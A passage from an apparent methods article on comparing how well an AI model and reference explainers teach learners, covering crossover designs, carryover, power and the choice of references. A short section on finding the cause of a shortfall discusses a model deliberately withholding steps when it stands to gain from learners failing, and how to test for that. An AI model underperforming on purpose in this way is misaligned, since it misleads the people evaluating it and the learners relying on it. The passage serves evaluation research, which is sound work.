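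If some learners gain more from practice than others, the estimate becomes noisier but stays right on average. A standard deviation of 5 points in practice gains raises the variance from 302.5 to 327.5, so the study needs 103 learners instead of 95.

The analysis should weight the two orders equally, but a simple average won't do this if more learners drop out of one order than the other. If 60 learners who started with the engineer finish but only 35 who started with the model do, averaging all 95 differences gives a shortfall of 4.2 points. The evaluator should average the differences within each order, then take the midpoint of the two averages. In *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, Liu and Zhang (2026) simulated a more severe case, with twice as many people in one order as in the other. The true effect was 0.50, and the second session shifted everyone's outcome by 0.40. The simple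 average was off by 0.13, and its 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 7.7 percent of the time. They recommend a regression with one term for the session and another for the change in treatment effect between sessions. This regression gives the midpoint automatically, provided the standard errors treat each person's two scores as one cluster.

### When the first explainer affects the second score

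Practice helps learners equally whoever teaches them first, but carryover depends on the first explainer. Drug trials usually guard against carryover with a washout period, a pause long enough for the first drug to leave the body. Koner notes that crossovers don't suit treatments that permanently change the patient's condition, such as curative surgery. Shi and Ye add that a pause cannot remove carryover that works through habits. Their example is an HIV-prevention trial in which participants used a monthly vaginal ring for six months and a daily pill for another six, in random order. Someone used to the ring, which needs almost no effort, may find it harder to remember a daily pill. Explanations are more like surgery than like a drug that wears off, because a learner who has understood how to trace a fault is supposed to remember it.

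Liu and Zhang analyse carryover with potential outcomes, the scores that a person would get under each possible order of treatments. Only one order ever happens, but random assignment makes the averages comparable. Applied to the circuit study, their model is

score = the learner's baseline in that session + the engineer's advantage, if the engineer teaches that session + carryover from the first explainer, in the second session only

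The baseline can change between sessions, so it includes practice. The engineer's advantage and the carryover can both vary from learner to learner.

Now suppose the engineer teaches a general method, such as testing the middle of a chain of gates to find which half contains the fault. Learners who start with the engineer keep using this method while they read the model's explanations, and it adds 4 points to their second score. The model's explanations have no similar effect on later scores. With a practice effect of 3 points, the averages are as follows.

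| Order | First test | Second test | Engineer minus model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer, then model | 70 | 65 + 3 + 4 = 72 | −2 |
| Model, then engineer | 65 | 70 + 3 + 0 = 73 | 8 |

The average of −2 and 8 is 3, so a shortfall of 5 points is measured as 3, because the model is credited with what the engineer taught. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* describes the same problem in medicine, where a placebo can seem to work if patients take it while an earlier drug is still active.

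The carryover gap is the average carryover after the model minus the average carryover after the engineer, here 0 − 4 = −4 points. The first tests alone show the true shortfall, 70 − 65 = 5. The second tests alone show the shortfall plus the gap, 73 − 72 = 1. The pooled estimate, which averages the two comparisons, equals

true shortfall + carryover gap / 2

Pooling therefore requires only that carryover be the same on average in both orders, not that it be zero. If the model also taught a method that added 4 points to later scores, those points would act like extra practice and cancel.

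A study with 95 learners has 80 percent power to detect a shortfall of 5 points, but if that shortfall appears as only 3 points, power falls to about 39 percent. Recruiting 264 learners would restore 80 percent power, but the estimate would still center on 3 points instead of 5. With 95 learners, the 95 percent interval contains the true 5 points in about 80 percent of studies. With 1,000 learners, that falls to about 5 percent because the interval narrows around 3.

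Carryover can also exaggerate a shortfall. If learners who have understood the engineer get bored and skim the model's explanations, they do worse on the second test, which makes the explanations look worse than they are. Shi and Ye show that this is the more dangerous direction when testing whether a shortfall exists, because it produces false positives, while carryover that shrinks the estimate only reduces power. For an evaluator who hopes to show that the model teaches as well as the engineer, shrinking the estimate is more dangerous, because it can hide a real shortfall. An equivalence test with a limit of 5 points needs about 104 learners in a crossover. It should wrongly pass a model that is 5 points worse only 5 percent of the time, but a carryover gap of −4 points raises that to about 32 percent.

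Carryover may produce a false shortfall between equally good explainers. One explainer might teach a general method and another a set of tips for these particular circuits. Learners could score the same after either, but only the method would still help them in the next session. Koner recounts an argument by Willan and Pater that psychological carryover should not occur unless the treatments themselves differ in effect, but this example makes that doubtful for teaching.

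### Why a carryover test doesn't settle the matter

In 1965 Grizzle proposed checking for carryover before deciding how to analyse a crossover. The test adds each learner's two scores and compares the average sum between the two orders. Every learner has studied with both explainers and practised once, so without carryover the averages should be equal. In the table above they are 142 and 138, which gives the 4-point gap. If the difference is significant, the analyst uses only the first session. Otherwise, the analyst pools both sessions.

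Adding a learner's two scores counts the learner's ability twice, whereas subtracting them cancels it. In the circuit example, the variance of the sum is 1,002.5, more than three times that of the difference, and with 95 learners the estimated gap has a standard error of 6.5 points. The test would detect a gap of 4 points only about 9 percent of the time. Grizzle knew the test was weak and recommended a significance level of 10 percent, but even then it would detect the gap only about 16 percent of the time. For 80 percent power it would need about 1,965 learners, nearly five times as many as the between-subject study that the crossover was supposed to replace.

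Liu and Zhang show that the carryover test has less power than a simple comparison of the first sessions whenever a person's two scores are positively correlated and the gap is no larger than the treatment effect. They demonstrate this with a survey experiment in which 453 people rated their support for government spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor", in random order, using a three-point scale. The carryover test detected no gap, even after Liu and Zhang created one by subtracting 0.20 points from the second answers of everyone who had seen "welfare" first. For comparison, the difference between the two wordings was only about 0.28 points.

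Grizzle's procedure has a second flaw, even when there is no carryover. The carryover test will still be significant by chance in 5 percent of studies. This tends to happen when the first-session comparison is far off, say because most of the quick learners started with the engineer. That group's sums are then high too, so the chance imbalance looks like carryover. The analyst then discards the second session and reports only the first, where the imbalance has distorted the comparison. In the circuit study, the reported interval misses the true shortfall in about 55 percent of the cases where the test is significant by chance.

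Across all studies without carryover, the nominal 95 percent intervals contain the true shortfall about 92 percent of the time. With a carryover gap of −4 points, this coverage falls to about 79 percent for the circuit study. Peter Freeman analysed this problem in 1989 for a standard statistical model, and Liu and Zhang reproduce his figures. A nominal 5 percent test gave false positives 8.5 percent of the time without carryover and just over 50 percent of the time with the most unfavourable amount of carryover. Liu and Zhang extend the result to unequal groups and data that don't follow a bell curve. They also prove that without a carryover gap, the intervals contain the true shortfall less often than they should exactly when pooling is more accurate than using the first session alone, which is the only case where the crossover was worth running.

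Koner describes a repair by Senn, which tests the first session at the product of the two significance levels, or 0.5 percent when they are 10 and 5 percent. This controls false positives, but a first-session comparison of 95 learners at that level would detect a 5-point shortfall only about 7 percent of the time. Senn (2022), in *Viewpoint*, advises against the two-step procedure altogether and complains that researchers still use it more than 30 years after Freeman. A trial of the Alzheimer's drug donepezil, *A double-blind placebo-controlled cross-over clinical trial of DONepezil In Posterior cortical atrophy*, used the carryover test to select the analysis separately for each cognitive test. It used only the first session for simple calculation, but pooled both sessions for locating numbers and cancelling letters. *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson's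 disease* found no evidence that any of the 36 two-order trials it identified had controlled for carryover.

### Remedies and their costs

The most natural remedy is to have each explainer teach a learner a different topic. One group might learn about circuits from the engineer and about faults in heating systems from the model, and another group the reverse. Half of each group starts with the engineer, which makes four groups. Each topic then appears equally often with each explainer and in each session, so the comparison between explainers stays fair even if heating systems are harder.

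Using separate topics makes the comparison noisier, because people who are good at circuits aren't always good at heating systems. If true scores on the two topics correlate at 0.5, the study needs 135 learners instead of 95. If they don't correlate at all, it needs 205, and the design reduces the number of learners only because each one gives two scores. Both explainers must also be comparably skilled at both topics. The result is an average over the two topics, so a large shortfall on one and none on the other may go unnoticed. Some carryover will also remain, since a learner who finds out how to test the middle of a chain in a circuit can do the same in a heating system.

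Even when both explainers cover the same topic, learners need a different set of questions each time, or they will remember the answers. The two test forms don't have to be equally hard. If everyone takes form 1 in the first session and form 2 in the second, a difference in difficulty acts like a practice effect, and counterbalancing the order of the explainers removes it. The evaluator must avoid always using one form after the engineer and the other after the model. A second form doubles the number of items to write, and it doesn't prevent learners from carrying methods over from one session to the next.

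Adding sessions can make carryover measurable. *Extension of Grizzle's Classic Crossover Design* recommends a third session that repeats one of the two treatments. *The performance of a two-stage analysis of ABAB/BABA crossover trials* (2011) explains that with four sessions in the orders ABAB and BABA, researchers can estimate the gap from comparisons within each person, so differences between people no longer obscure it. But that analysis assumes that carryover lasts for one session and depends only on the previous treatment. Neither assumption is safe for explanations, because a method learned in the first session is still useful in the fourth. *Principled analysis of crossover designs* (2025) avoids the first assumption by defining a separate carryover effect for each earlier session, though every extra effect makes the data harder to interpret.

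#### Three or more explainers

With four explainers there are 24 possible orders, and the evaluator usually wants to use fewer. A Latin square is a set of orders in which each explainer appears once in every position. If A is the engineer, B is the model, and C and D are two other reference explainers, the simplest Latin square uses the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. This cancels the effect of practice, but the model comes directly after the engineer in three of the four orders. If the engineer's method adds 4 points in the next session only, the model's average rises by 3 points while C's and D's stay the same, and the model's 5-point shortfall against the engineer looks like 2 points.

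A Williams square is a Latin square in which each explainer directly follows every other explainer equally often. For four explainers, the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB form one. The engineer's carryover now spreads evenly over the other three, each of whom gains 1 point, and the shortfall appears to be 4 points. The evaluator can also estimate this carryover by adding a term for the previous explainer to the analysis. An odd number of explainers generally requires two squares, so three explainers need all six possible orders.

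The improvement from 2 to 4 points depends on the carryover fading after one session. Each of the other explainers teaches after the engineer in two of the four orders of the Williams square. If learners keep the engineer's method for good, the other explainers gain 2 points on average, and the shortfall appears to be 3 points, as it did with two explainers. Four sessions also take each learner more than three hours, and some will leave before the end.

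#### Using the first session alone, or reporting how large a gap would matter

The first session of a crossover is a complete between-subject study with no carryover. Analysing it alone gives an unbiased estimate, but with 95 learners the standard error is 3.7 points and the power to detect a 5-point shortfall is about 27 percent. The evaluator should decide before seeing the data whether this or the pooled estimate is the main result, because choosing afterwards reintroduces the problems of Grizzle's procedure.

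Liu and Zhang prefer to pool and to report how large a carryover gap would overturn the conclusion. Let t be the pooled estimate divided by its standard error. The smallest gap that would make a significant result no longer significant is

2 × (1 − 1.96 / t) × pooled estimate

If the 95 learners show a shortfall of 5 points, t is 2.8 and the formula gives 3 points. Carryover after the model would have to exceed carryover after the engineer by at least that much to explain the shortfall away. If the engineer's method stays with learners, the gap runs in the opposite direction, and the real shortfall is, if anything, larger than the measured one.

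The same reasoning applies to a study that finds no shortfall, where the engineer's method is the main concern. An estimate of 0 with a standard error of 1.8 points has an interval from −3.5 to 3.5, which seems to exclude a 5-point shortfall. Allowing for a gap of −4 points changes the interval to −1.5 to 5.5, which includes a 5-point shortfall.

Liu and Zhang applied the formula to eight papers with significant pooled estimates. On average, a gap would have had to be about 1.17 times the estimate to overturn the result, and the measured gaps averaged about 0.35 times the estimate. This is reassuring for survey experiments, but they mostly vary messages or question wording, so participants have little to learn. The gaps could well be larger when someone teaches a skill. Experiments that measured practice and order effects in learning are a better guide to plausible values for teaching.

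### Which design to choose

The table compares the options for the circuit study, assuming 80 percent power to detect a 5-point shortfall when there is no carryover gap.

| Design | Learners | Hours of learners' time | Effect of a −4 point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | 410 | 342 | None |
| Separate groups with a 20-item pretest (correlation 0.7) | 210 | 245 | None |
| Both explainers, same topic | 95 | 158 | Shortfall looks like 3 points |
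| Both explainers, separate topics (correlation 0.5) | 135 | 225 | Smaller if little of the method transfers |

A crossover can keep its advantage in power even when carryover shrinks the estimate considerably. Koner and Shi and Ye give equivalent conditions for this. In the circuit study, a crossover has more power than separate groups with the same number of learners as long as the gap is smaller than about 5.2 points. But this comparison favors the crossover, because each of its learners spends twice as long in the study. For the same number of hours, the evaluator could teach 190 learners once each and have about 48 percent power. With a gap of 4 points, the crossover has 39 percent power, and it has more power than teaching 190 learners once only when the gap is below about 3.2 points.

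Separate groups are better when both explainers teach the same lasting skill, when learners are easy to recruit, or when the study needs to estimate the size of the shortfall as well as detect it. They are also safer for claims of equivalence, because carryover can make the explainers look more alike than they are. A good pretest reduces the number of learners needed without introducing carryover.

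A crossover makes sense when learners are scarce or differ greatly, and there is a specific reason to expect similar carryover in both orders. For example, the topics may have little in common, or the learners may be models that the evaluator can reset between explainers. Without such a reason, a crossover can still show that a shortfall exists if any carryover is likely to favour the tested model, but it will probably underestimate the size of the shortfall.

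Liu and Zhang generally advise collecting the second session anyway, because it often takes little extra effort and the evaluator can still fall back on the first. This makes sense in a survey where the second session is one more question. When it means another 50 minutes of reading and testing, the evaluator may do better to spend that time on a new learner.

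## How many reference explainers are needed

Every design so far compares the model with one engineer. Recruiting more learners makes that comparison more precise, but it can't show whether the engineer is typical. An engineer who explains unusually well or badly will make the model look worse or better than it would beside a typical one.

The evaluator may want to know whether the model teaches worse than one specific engineer, or whether it teaches worse than people equally good at the task usually do. A sample of learners is enough to answer the first question. The second also requires a sample of reference explainers, because people who are equally good at a task differ in how well they explain it.

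Suppose that engineers who find faults about as reliably as the model differ in how well they teach, so that their learners' average scores vary from engineer to engineer with a standard deviation of 4 points. Two engineers picked at random will then differ by 5 points or more about 38 percent of the time. Suppose also that the model teaches like an engineer picked at random from this group. A study with 205 learners for the model and 205 for one engineer would report a significant difference about 56 percent of the time, and the model would be behind in half of those cases. With 2,000 learners per group, the study would report a significant difference about 84 percent of the time. As with test items, adding learners only makes the evaluator more certain of a difference that depends on which engineer was picked.

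Judd and colleagues point out that the same problem arises in psychotherapy trials when researchers leave the therapists out of the analysis. When each learner has only one explainer, learners are nested within explainers. In this kind of design, adding learners generally can't bring power to 100 percent, but adding explainers can.

### How much equally skilled explainers differ

The 4 points are an assumption, but some data suggest they are about right. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, had 11 teacher models write out their reasoning on 5,000 math problems. They trained five student models on each teacher's solutions and tested them on four math benchmarks. Each student's average score varied between teachers, with a standard deviation of 5.1 to 6.9 points depending on the student.

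Those teachers' own accuracy ranged from 71 to 92 percent. Among the five between 82 and 88 percent, the standard deviation was 3.3 to 5.7 points, so matching on skill narrows the spread but leaves much of it. The teachers Magistral-Small and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus solved 71 and 73 percent of the problems, yet Magistral's students scored 8 to 15 points higher than Phi's.

Research on psychotherapy provides a rough check with people. *Implementation of Cognitive Therapy for PTSD in routine clinical care* cites a meta-analysis in which differences between therapists accounted for 8.6 percent of the variance in outcomes on average, and a study of 6,146 patients that found about 5 percent. If explainers accounted for 5 percent of the variance in the circuit scores, the standard deviation between them would be about 4.1 points, and at 8.6 percent it would be about 5.5. These shares look small because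 patients, like learners, differ so much from one another.

### Below average, or outside the usual range

"Worse than explainers of its skill usually are" can mean that the model teaches worse than the average reference explainer, or that it teaches worse than all but a few reference explainers.

For the comparison with the average, the spread between references adds a term to the standard error:

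standard error² = variance between references / number of references + variance of a learner's score × (1 / learners taught by the model + 1 / learners taught by references)

To detect a 5-point shortfall with 80 percent power, the squared standard error can be at most 3.19. With five references, the first term alone is 16 / 5 = 3.2, just over the limit, so no number of learners is enough. With ten references, the study needs about 410 learners for the model and another 410 spread over the references. With twenty, it needs about 275 for each. These numbers are somewhat too low, because the evaluator also has to estimate the spread from the references in the study.

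Neuropsychologists have a test for the other meaning. They often have a single patient with brain damage and a small group of healthy people, and want to know whether the patient's score is abnormally low. Rittmo and McIntosh, in *The R package singcar*, set out the method that Crawford and Howell made popular in 1998. For explainers, with m references, the model's teaching counts as abnormally poor if

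shortfall > t × standard deviation of the reference explainers' averages × √(1 + 1/m)

Here t is the 95th percentile of a t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. The test is one-sided because the evaluator asks only whether the model is worse. The 1/m term accounts for uncertainty in the references' average. The 1 is included because the model is a single explainer, and even an ordinary explainer can differ from the average.

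With five references and a standard deviation of 4 points, the threshold is 2.13 × 4 × √1.2, which is about 9.3 points. The table lists the threshold for other numbers of references. The third column accounts for the chance variation from teaching only 50 learners per explainer, which raises the standard deviation of the observed averages from 4 to about 4.7 points.

| Reference explainers | Threshold, endless learners | Threshold, 50 learners per explainer | Learners in all, 50 per explainer |
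|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30.9 | 36.7 | 150 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 16.0 | 200 |
| 5 | 9.3 | 11.1 | 300 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 9.1 | 550 |
| 20 | 7.1 | 8.4 | 1,050 |
| 50 | 6.8 | 8.0 | 2,550 |
| Endless | 6.6 | 7.8 | – |

The threshold never falls below 6.6 points, because 5 percent of the reference explainers are at least that far below their average. Even if data from thousands of learners established that the model is exactly 5 points below the average engineer, that shortfall would still be ordinary, since about 11 percent of engineers would teach as badly or worse.

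The p-value of this test estimates that percentage directly. Rittmo and McIntosh give the example of DF, a patient whose brain damage impairs her recognition of shapes. Most people feel that a small object is heavier than a large one of the same weight, and researchers expected this illusion to be weaker in DF when she could see the objects. Comparing her with 28 healthy people gave a p-value of 0.048, so about 5 percent of healthy people should show a weaker illusion than hers. The 95 percent interval ran from 1 to 12 percent, which is wide for 28 controls.

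Leaving out the 1 in the formula gives a one-sample t-test, which tests only whether the model is below average. The CBU statistics Wiki's *Comparing a single (patient) score to controls* explains that this test treats the single score as a constant. With five references, an evaluator who used it to look for abnormal explainers would flag about 22 percent of ordinary ones, and with twenty, about 35 percent. Crawford and Garthwaite's *Single case research in neuropsychology* compared five t-tests that researchers had used on single patients. Three of them were the same test and had grossly inflated false positives, while Crawford and Howell's was one of the other two.

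Which meaning matters depends on the decision. A company that wants to replace its engineers with the model should care about the average, since its trainees will lose 5 points whether or not some engineers are just as bad. An evaluator who suspects something is wrong with the model's explanations needs to know whether the shortfall is unusual. But a shortfall under the threshold doesn't rule out a serious fault, because such a fault could still produce a shortfall of ordinary size.

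### Where extra references stop helping

Most of the penalty for having few references comes from not knowing how much they differ. If the true standard deviation is 4 points, the standard deviation observed among five references will fall between 1.4 and 6.7 points in 95 percent of studies, so the threshold in a particular study could be 3 points or 16. With thirty references, the range for the observed standard deviation narrows to between 3 and 5 points. *Heterogeneity in Patient-Reported Outcomes following Low-Intensity Mental Health Interventions* likewise recommends at least 30 therapists for a precise estimate of how much therapists differ. An evaluator who can take the standard deviation from a large earlier study needs far fewer references. If it is known to be 4 points, the threshold with five references falls from 9.3 to 7.2 points.

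The number of learners also limits how many references are useful. Suppose the evaluator can recruit about 1,050 learners and divides them equally among the model and the references. The threshold falls from 9.9 points with five references to 8.5 with ten and 8.4 with twenty, then rises to 8.7 with thirty because each explainer has too few learners. Ten to twenty references seem reasonable here, and ten are much easier to find.

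Dividing the learners unequally, with more for the model than for each reference, works better. *Maximising the power of comparing single cases* (2007) shows by simulation that retesting the single patient increases power, and giving the model more learners is the equivalent for an explainer. With twenty references and 50 learners for each, teaching 200 learners with the model instead of 50 lowers the threshold from 8.4 to about 7.5 points. This reduces the noise in the model's average but not the spread between references.

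Even so, power stays low. In an example by Rittmo and McIntosh, a patient whose expected score is two standard deviations below average is compared with 16 controls, and the test detects the deficit 58 percent of the time. An unlimited number of controls would raise that only to about 64 percent. In the circuit study, two standard deviations equal 8 points. If models of a certain kind taught 8 points worse than engineers on average and varied among themselves as much as engineers do, more than a third of them would pass the test however many engineers took part.

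An evaluator who wants to make a claim about a kind of model can test several models of that kind. The evaluator then compares the average for a sample of models with the average for a sample of engineers, so the limit of 6.6 points no longer applies. With 50 learners per explainer, about 15 models and 15 engineers (1,500 learners in total) are enough to detect an average shortfall of 5 points with 80 percent power, but the result gives little information about any single model.

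### Choosing the references

Reference explainers have to match the model in skill, and a short test can't establish that they do. If the model and an engineer each find 85 of 100 faults, the estimated difference between their success rates has a standard error of about 5 points, so one could still be 10 points better than the other. Another approach is to use only problems that every explainer solved. Roytburg and colleagues did this with their 12 reasoning models, which differed widely in overall accuracy. This guarantees that each explainer had a right answer to explain, but removes the hardest problems, where explanations may matter most.

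Length is harder to handle. In the same study, Gemma-3-12B wrote an average of 686 tokens (word fragments) per problem and OpenReasoning-32B wrote 5,716. Roytburg and colleagues adjusted for length to check whether it explained their ranking of the models, and the adjusted ranking still correlated at 0.73 with the original. But choosing how much to write is part of explaining well. If the model's explanations fail because they are too short, requiring equal length removes the fault the evaluator is looking for. A sensible approach is to measure the shortfall both without a length limit and with a common one, and to treat the difference as the part due to length.

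Format and material are simpler. If the engineer can look up the component manual and the model can't, part of the model's shortfall comes from not having the manual. Roytburg and colleagues left out the leading commercial models because their providers release only summaries of the models' reasoning, and comparing a summary with a full trace would be unfair. Human supervision causes a similar problem. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 17 expert tutors supervised the AI tutor and took responsibility for all its exchanges with students. That was right in a school, but it meant the study tested the model together with a tutor who could catch its worst explanations.

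Strict matching also narrows the population to which the result applies. The psychotherapy meta-analysis found larger differences between therapists when they were inexperienced and had no treatment manual. Giving all the engineers a fixed template would probably make them more alike and lower the threshold, but the model could then be called abnormal only in comparison with engineers who follow the template. Judd and colleagues make the same point about restricting variance in general. *AI-supported teaching and student engagement*, an extreme case, compared AI-supported with conventional teaching in four existing classes, all taught by the same instructor from the same syllabus and a standard script. This design removes differences between teachers, but it can't show how the comparison would turn out with a different teacher.

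If the model is meant to replace human experts, they are the natural references, but they are expensive, and a good teacher among them may be hard to match in skill. Other models are cheap, but many of them are related. If half of the variance between models comes from differences between model families, twenty references from four families estimate the average only about as well as seven unrelated ones.

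The evaluator can also use the same model as its own reference, under different instructions. Both explainers then have the same knowledge and access to material, and there is no variation between references to account for, so the ordinary formula for two groups of learners applies. Therapy trials sometimes use a similar approach, called a crossed design, in which every therapist delivers every treatment. *Orthogonal Factorial Designs for Trials of Therapist‐Delivered Interventions* describes this as a way to separate the therapist's effect from the treatment's. *Psychotherapy integration under scrutiny* warns that a therapist may still believe in one treatment more than the other, or be better at it, and may carry habits over between them. Using a fresh session for each explanation prevents carryover in a model, but the model may still follow one set of instructions better than the other.

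### From a shortfall to its cause

In Yang and colleagues' results, GPT-OSS-20B has a large and unusual shortfall compared with the other four teachers whose accuracy is between 82 and 88 percent. The student Qwen-2.5-7B scored 42.7 after learning from GPT-OSS-20B and averaged 51.0 after learning from the other four. Those four scores had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, which puts the threshold at 4.8, well below the shortfall of 8.3. The shortfall also exceeds the threshold for three of the other four students. These comparisons somewhat overstate the case, because GPT-OSS-20B was singled out after the scores were known, and three of the four reference teachers belong to the Qwen family and may be more alike than independent teachers would be.

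Even if the shortfall is real, these numbers are not evidence that GPT-OSS-20B deliberately explained less well than it could. Yang and colleagues suspect that students have trouble learning from reasoning in an unfamiliar style from a distant model family. All five students were Qwen or Llama models, so testing students from other families could show whether the explanations are poor or just poorly suited to these students. Poor fit can't fully explain every poor teacher's results, though, since Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus came last with all five students.

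A confirmed shortfall is compatible with at least four causes, and the evaluator needs a further comparison for each.

| Possible cause | Comparison to add | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of teaching skill | Someone who writes well but can't find faults rewrites the model's explanations | Learners do as well with the rewritten versions as with the references |
| Poor fit to these learners | Learners with a different background study the same explanations | The shortfall shrinks or disappears |
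| Knowledge that is hard to put into words | Learners watch the model test circuits step by step, without commentary | Learners gain more from watching than from the explanations |
| Deliberate withholding | The same model explains under instructions that differ only in what it stands to gain or lose if learners succeed | Learners do worse when the model has a reason to want them to fail |

The rewriter must not know how to find faults, or they may supply a missing step without noticing. If rewriting doesn't help, the decisive step probably isn't in the text. That could be because the model can't put it into words or because it left it out on purpose. Watching the model work doesn't show which, since a model that withholds a step from its explanations might still use it where observers can see.

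An evaluator should expect some shortfalls, such as missing steps, even from models that have no reason to withhold anything. Roytburg and colleagues point out that developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct final answers. This training doesn't reward models for showing work that someone else can follow. Across the 12 models in their study, the more accurate ones tended to be slightly less useful to weaker readers.

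The comparison of incentives comes closest to testing for withholding, but it requires many learners. New instructions may change the length or tone of any explainer's answers, so the references should receive them too. The evaluator then uses four groups of learners to compare the shortfalls under the two sets of instructions. To detect a 5-point difference between the shortfalls, the study needs about 410 learners per group, or 1,640 in all. It should also use several wordings of each instruction, since a single pair may differ in some accidental way.

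If the model explains the decisive step under one set of instructions but omits it under the other, it can put the step into words, which rules out the third cause for that step. This doesn't establish a motive, because the model may have read the instructions as a request for a shorter answer or imitated how people tend to write in such a situation. If the incentives make no difference, the model may lack the skill, or it may withhold the step regardless of the incentives.

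## Experiments in which people learned from different explainers

The circuit study assumes figures such as a standard deviation of 15 points between learners. Experiments with real people can show whether such figures are realistic, and whether researchers have recruited enough learners to detect a 5-point shortfall. Most of these experiments compare explanations with no explanations, or one kind of teaching with another, rather than explainers of equal skill, but their learners differ just as much.

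The calculations below count a difference as detectable if it is at least 2.8 standard errors, which gives 80 percent power. The standard errors are approximate because they assume a learner standard deviation of 15 points unless a study supplies a better figure.

### Identifying what a model relies on

In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal tested which explanation methods help people predict a model's behaviour by comparing people's predictions before and after they saw explanations. Later researchers have used the same design, which shows whether explanations are better than none. But people can also learn a lot about a model from its inputs and outputs alone, so a more demanding test is whether an explanation helps them more than seeing those does.

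Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested this question in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*. They trained a neural network to tell apart two cartoon animals made of blocks, which differ in the position of their legs. In the training pictures, the animals' colour and block shape also correlated with the kind of animal, so the network learned to rely on those too. It largely ignored the background and the animals' posture. Participants had to say whether each of these five attributes was relevant to the network, so guessing would average 50 percent correct.

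A first study was run to check that a grid of 50 pictures, sorted by how certain the network was about each, left room for improvement. Of its 50 participants, 43 remained after exclusions. Everyone saw the same grid, so the within-subject comparison was between questions rather than explainers. On leg position, 86 percent answered correctly, but only 49 percent recognised that colour mattered. If a person's answers to two questions are unrelated, 43 people are enough to detect a gap of about 25 points between the questions.

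Sixt and colleagues preregistered their main study, fixing their hypotheses and tests before collecting data. The study was between-subject, with 80 people assigned to the grid and 80 to each of two explanation methods, counterfactuals and concepts. Counterfactuals are altered pictures that show what would have to change for the network to give a different answer. Concepts are highlighted regions that a program has picked out as important to the network. Sixt and colleagues excluded 48 people whose written answers showed copying or a serious misunderstanding, which left 71 with the grid, 62 with counterfactuals and 59 with concepts.

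The people who saw concepts averaged 32.2 percent, well below guessing and 49 points below the grid group. A study a quarter of the size would have detected that shortfall. The counterfactual group averaged 84.5 percent and the grid group 80.8 percent, not a significant difference (P = 0.441). The standard error of this comparison is about 3.6 points, so the study could detect a difference of about 10 points, or 11 after correcting for two comparisons. The confidence interval for the counterfactual group's advantage runs from about −3 to 11 points.

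If the grid is the reference explainer, this interval seems to rule out a 5-point shortfall for counterfactuals. But the study excluded 18 people from the counterfactual group and only 9 from the grid group, and some of them may have misunderstood the task because of the explanations. If all the excluded people were counted as guessing, the averages would be 76.7 percent for counterfactuals and 77.3 percent for the grid. Counterfactuals would no longer lead, and a 5-point shortfall would be well within the interval.

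The overall averages also hide large differences between the five questions.

| Attribute | Percent correct with the grid | Percent correct with counterfactuals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 85.9 | 100.0 | +14.1 |
| Colour | 59.2 | 82.3 | +23.1 |
| Background | 95.8 | 79.0 | −16.8 |
| Block shape | 93.0 | 90.3 | −2.7 |
| Posture | 70.4 | 71.0 | +0.6 |

The first three differences are significant even after correction for multiple tests. Counterfactuals helped people notice colour but misled some of them about the background, and the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Written answers suggest that this happened because the altered pictures also changed the background very slightly. Of the 21 participants who noticed, 12 concluded that the background mattered. Sixt and colleagues measured the changes with a second network. On a scale from 0 to 1, the background shifted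 by an average of 0.045, compared with 0.44 or more for colour, block shape and leg position. An evaluator who looked only at participants' average results would miss this fault, although it might be fairly easy to fix.

These differences give one of the few real estimates of how much an explainer's advantage varies between test items. Their standard deviation is about 14 points after subtracting the variation expected from sampling people, compared with the 10 points assumed for circuits. At 14 points, the circuit test would need at least 63 items to reach 80 percent power, rather than 32. The 14-point figure is pessimistic, because five questions chosen to be unlike each other probably vary more than 20 circuits would.

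Sixt and colleagues estimate that repeating the comparison with only one explanation method and the grid would cost about £1,400. With 80 people per group, that is just under £9 per person. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 275 people per group after exclusions and cost around £6,000 at the same rate.

### Predicting a language model's answers

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, applied the before-and-after design to a model's explanations of its own answers. Their 28 volunteers saw a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and had to predict how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. If the first question was whether a cheetah could outrun a car, the follow-up might be about a sports car. The volunteers made their predictions without explanations in the first phase and with GPT-4's explanations in the second.

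Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. Each phase had 700 judgments, 100 for each of seven types of follow-up question. If the judgments were all independent, the 2-point gain in accuracy would have a standard error of 2.6 points and a confidence interval from about −3 to 7. Under that assumption, a study of this size could detect only gains of about 7 points or more, and detecting a 2-point gain would require about 9,200 judgments per phase.

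The judgments probably weren't independent, because each volunteer gave about 25 per phase and seems to have answered the same questions twice. Across the seven question types, accuracy changed by −2, 1, 0, 4, 6, 4 and 2 points, a standard deviation of 2.7. If the judgments were independent, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6.4 points, and one as small as 2.7 would occur only about 2 percent of the time, so people probably repeated most of their first answers. This makes the comparison more precise, and the study may have been able to detect a gain of 3 or 4 points. That estimate depends on only seven numbers and leaves out differences between people in how much explanations help them.

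The fixed order is another problem, and more judgments would not remove it. Everyone saw the questions without explanations first, so the gain includes any effect of practice and of seeing a question again. If practice added 3 points, as in the circuit example, a 2-point gain would mean that the explanations did slight harm. Confidence might also rise when people see a question a second time. Counterbalancing is awkward here because volunteers who start with an explanation can't forget it. A control group that answers the questions twice without explanations would show how much of each increase comes from repetition.

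Even so, confidence rose by more than a quarter of the scale while accuracy barely changed, which is worrying. The volunteers' comments include cases where an explanation persuaded someone to abandon a correct prediction. One person read an explanation that compared mail carriers to more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would call police officers' work dangerous.

Hong and Roth also found that accuracy depended heavily on the type of follow-up. Without explanations, people were right 76 to 82 percent of the time when the follow-up closely resembled the original question, since they could predict the same answer again, but only 36 percent of the time when it reversed an assumption in the original. Explanations raised the 36 percent to only 40. An explanation that doesn't mention the changed assumption gives the learner little help in predicting the new answer. So the choice of follow-ups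 can determine how useful the same explanations appear, even with the same people.

### When almost nobody succeeds

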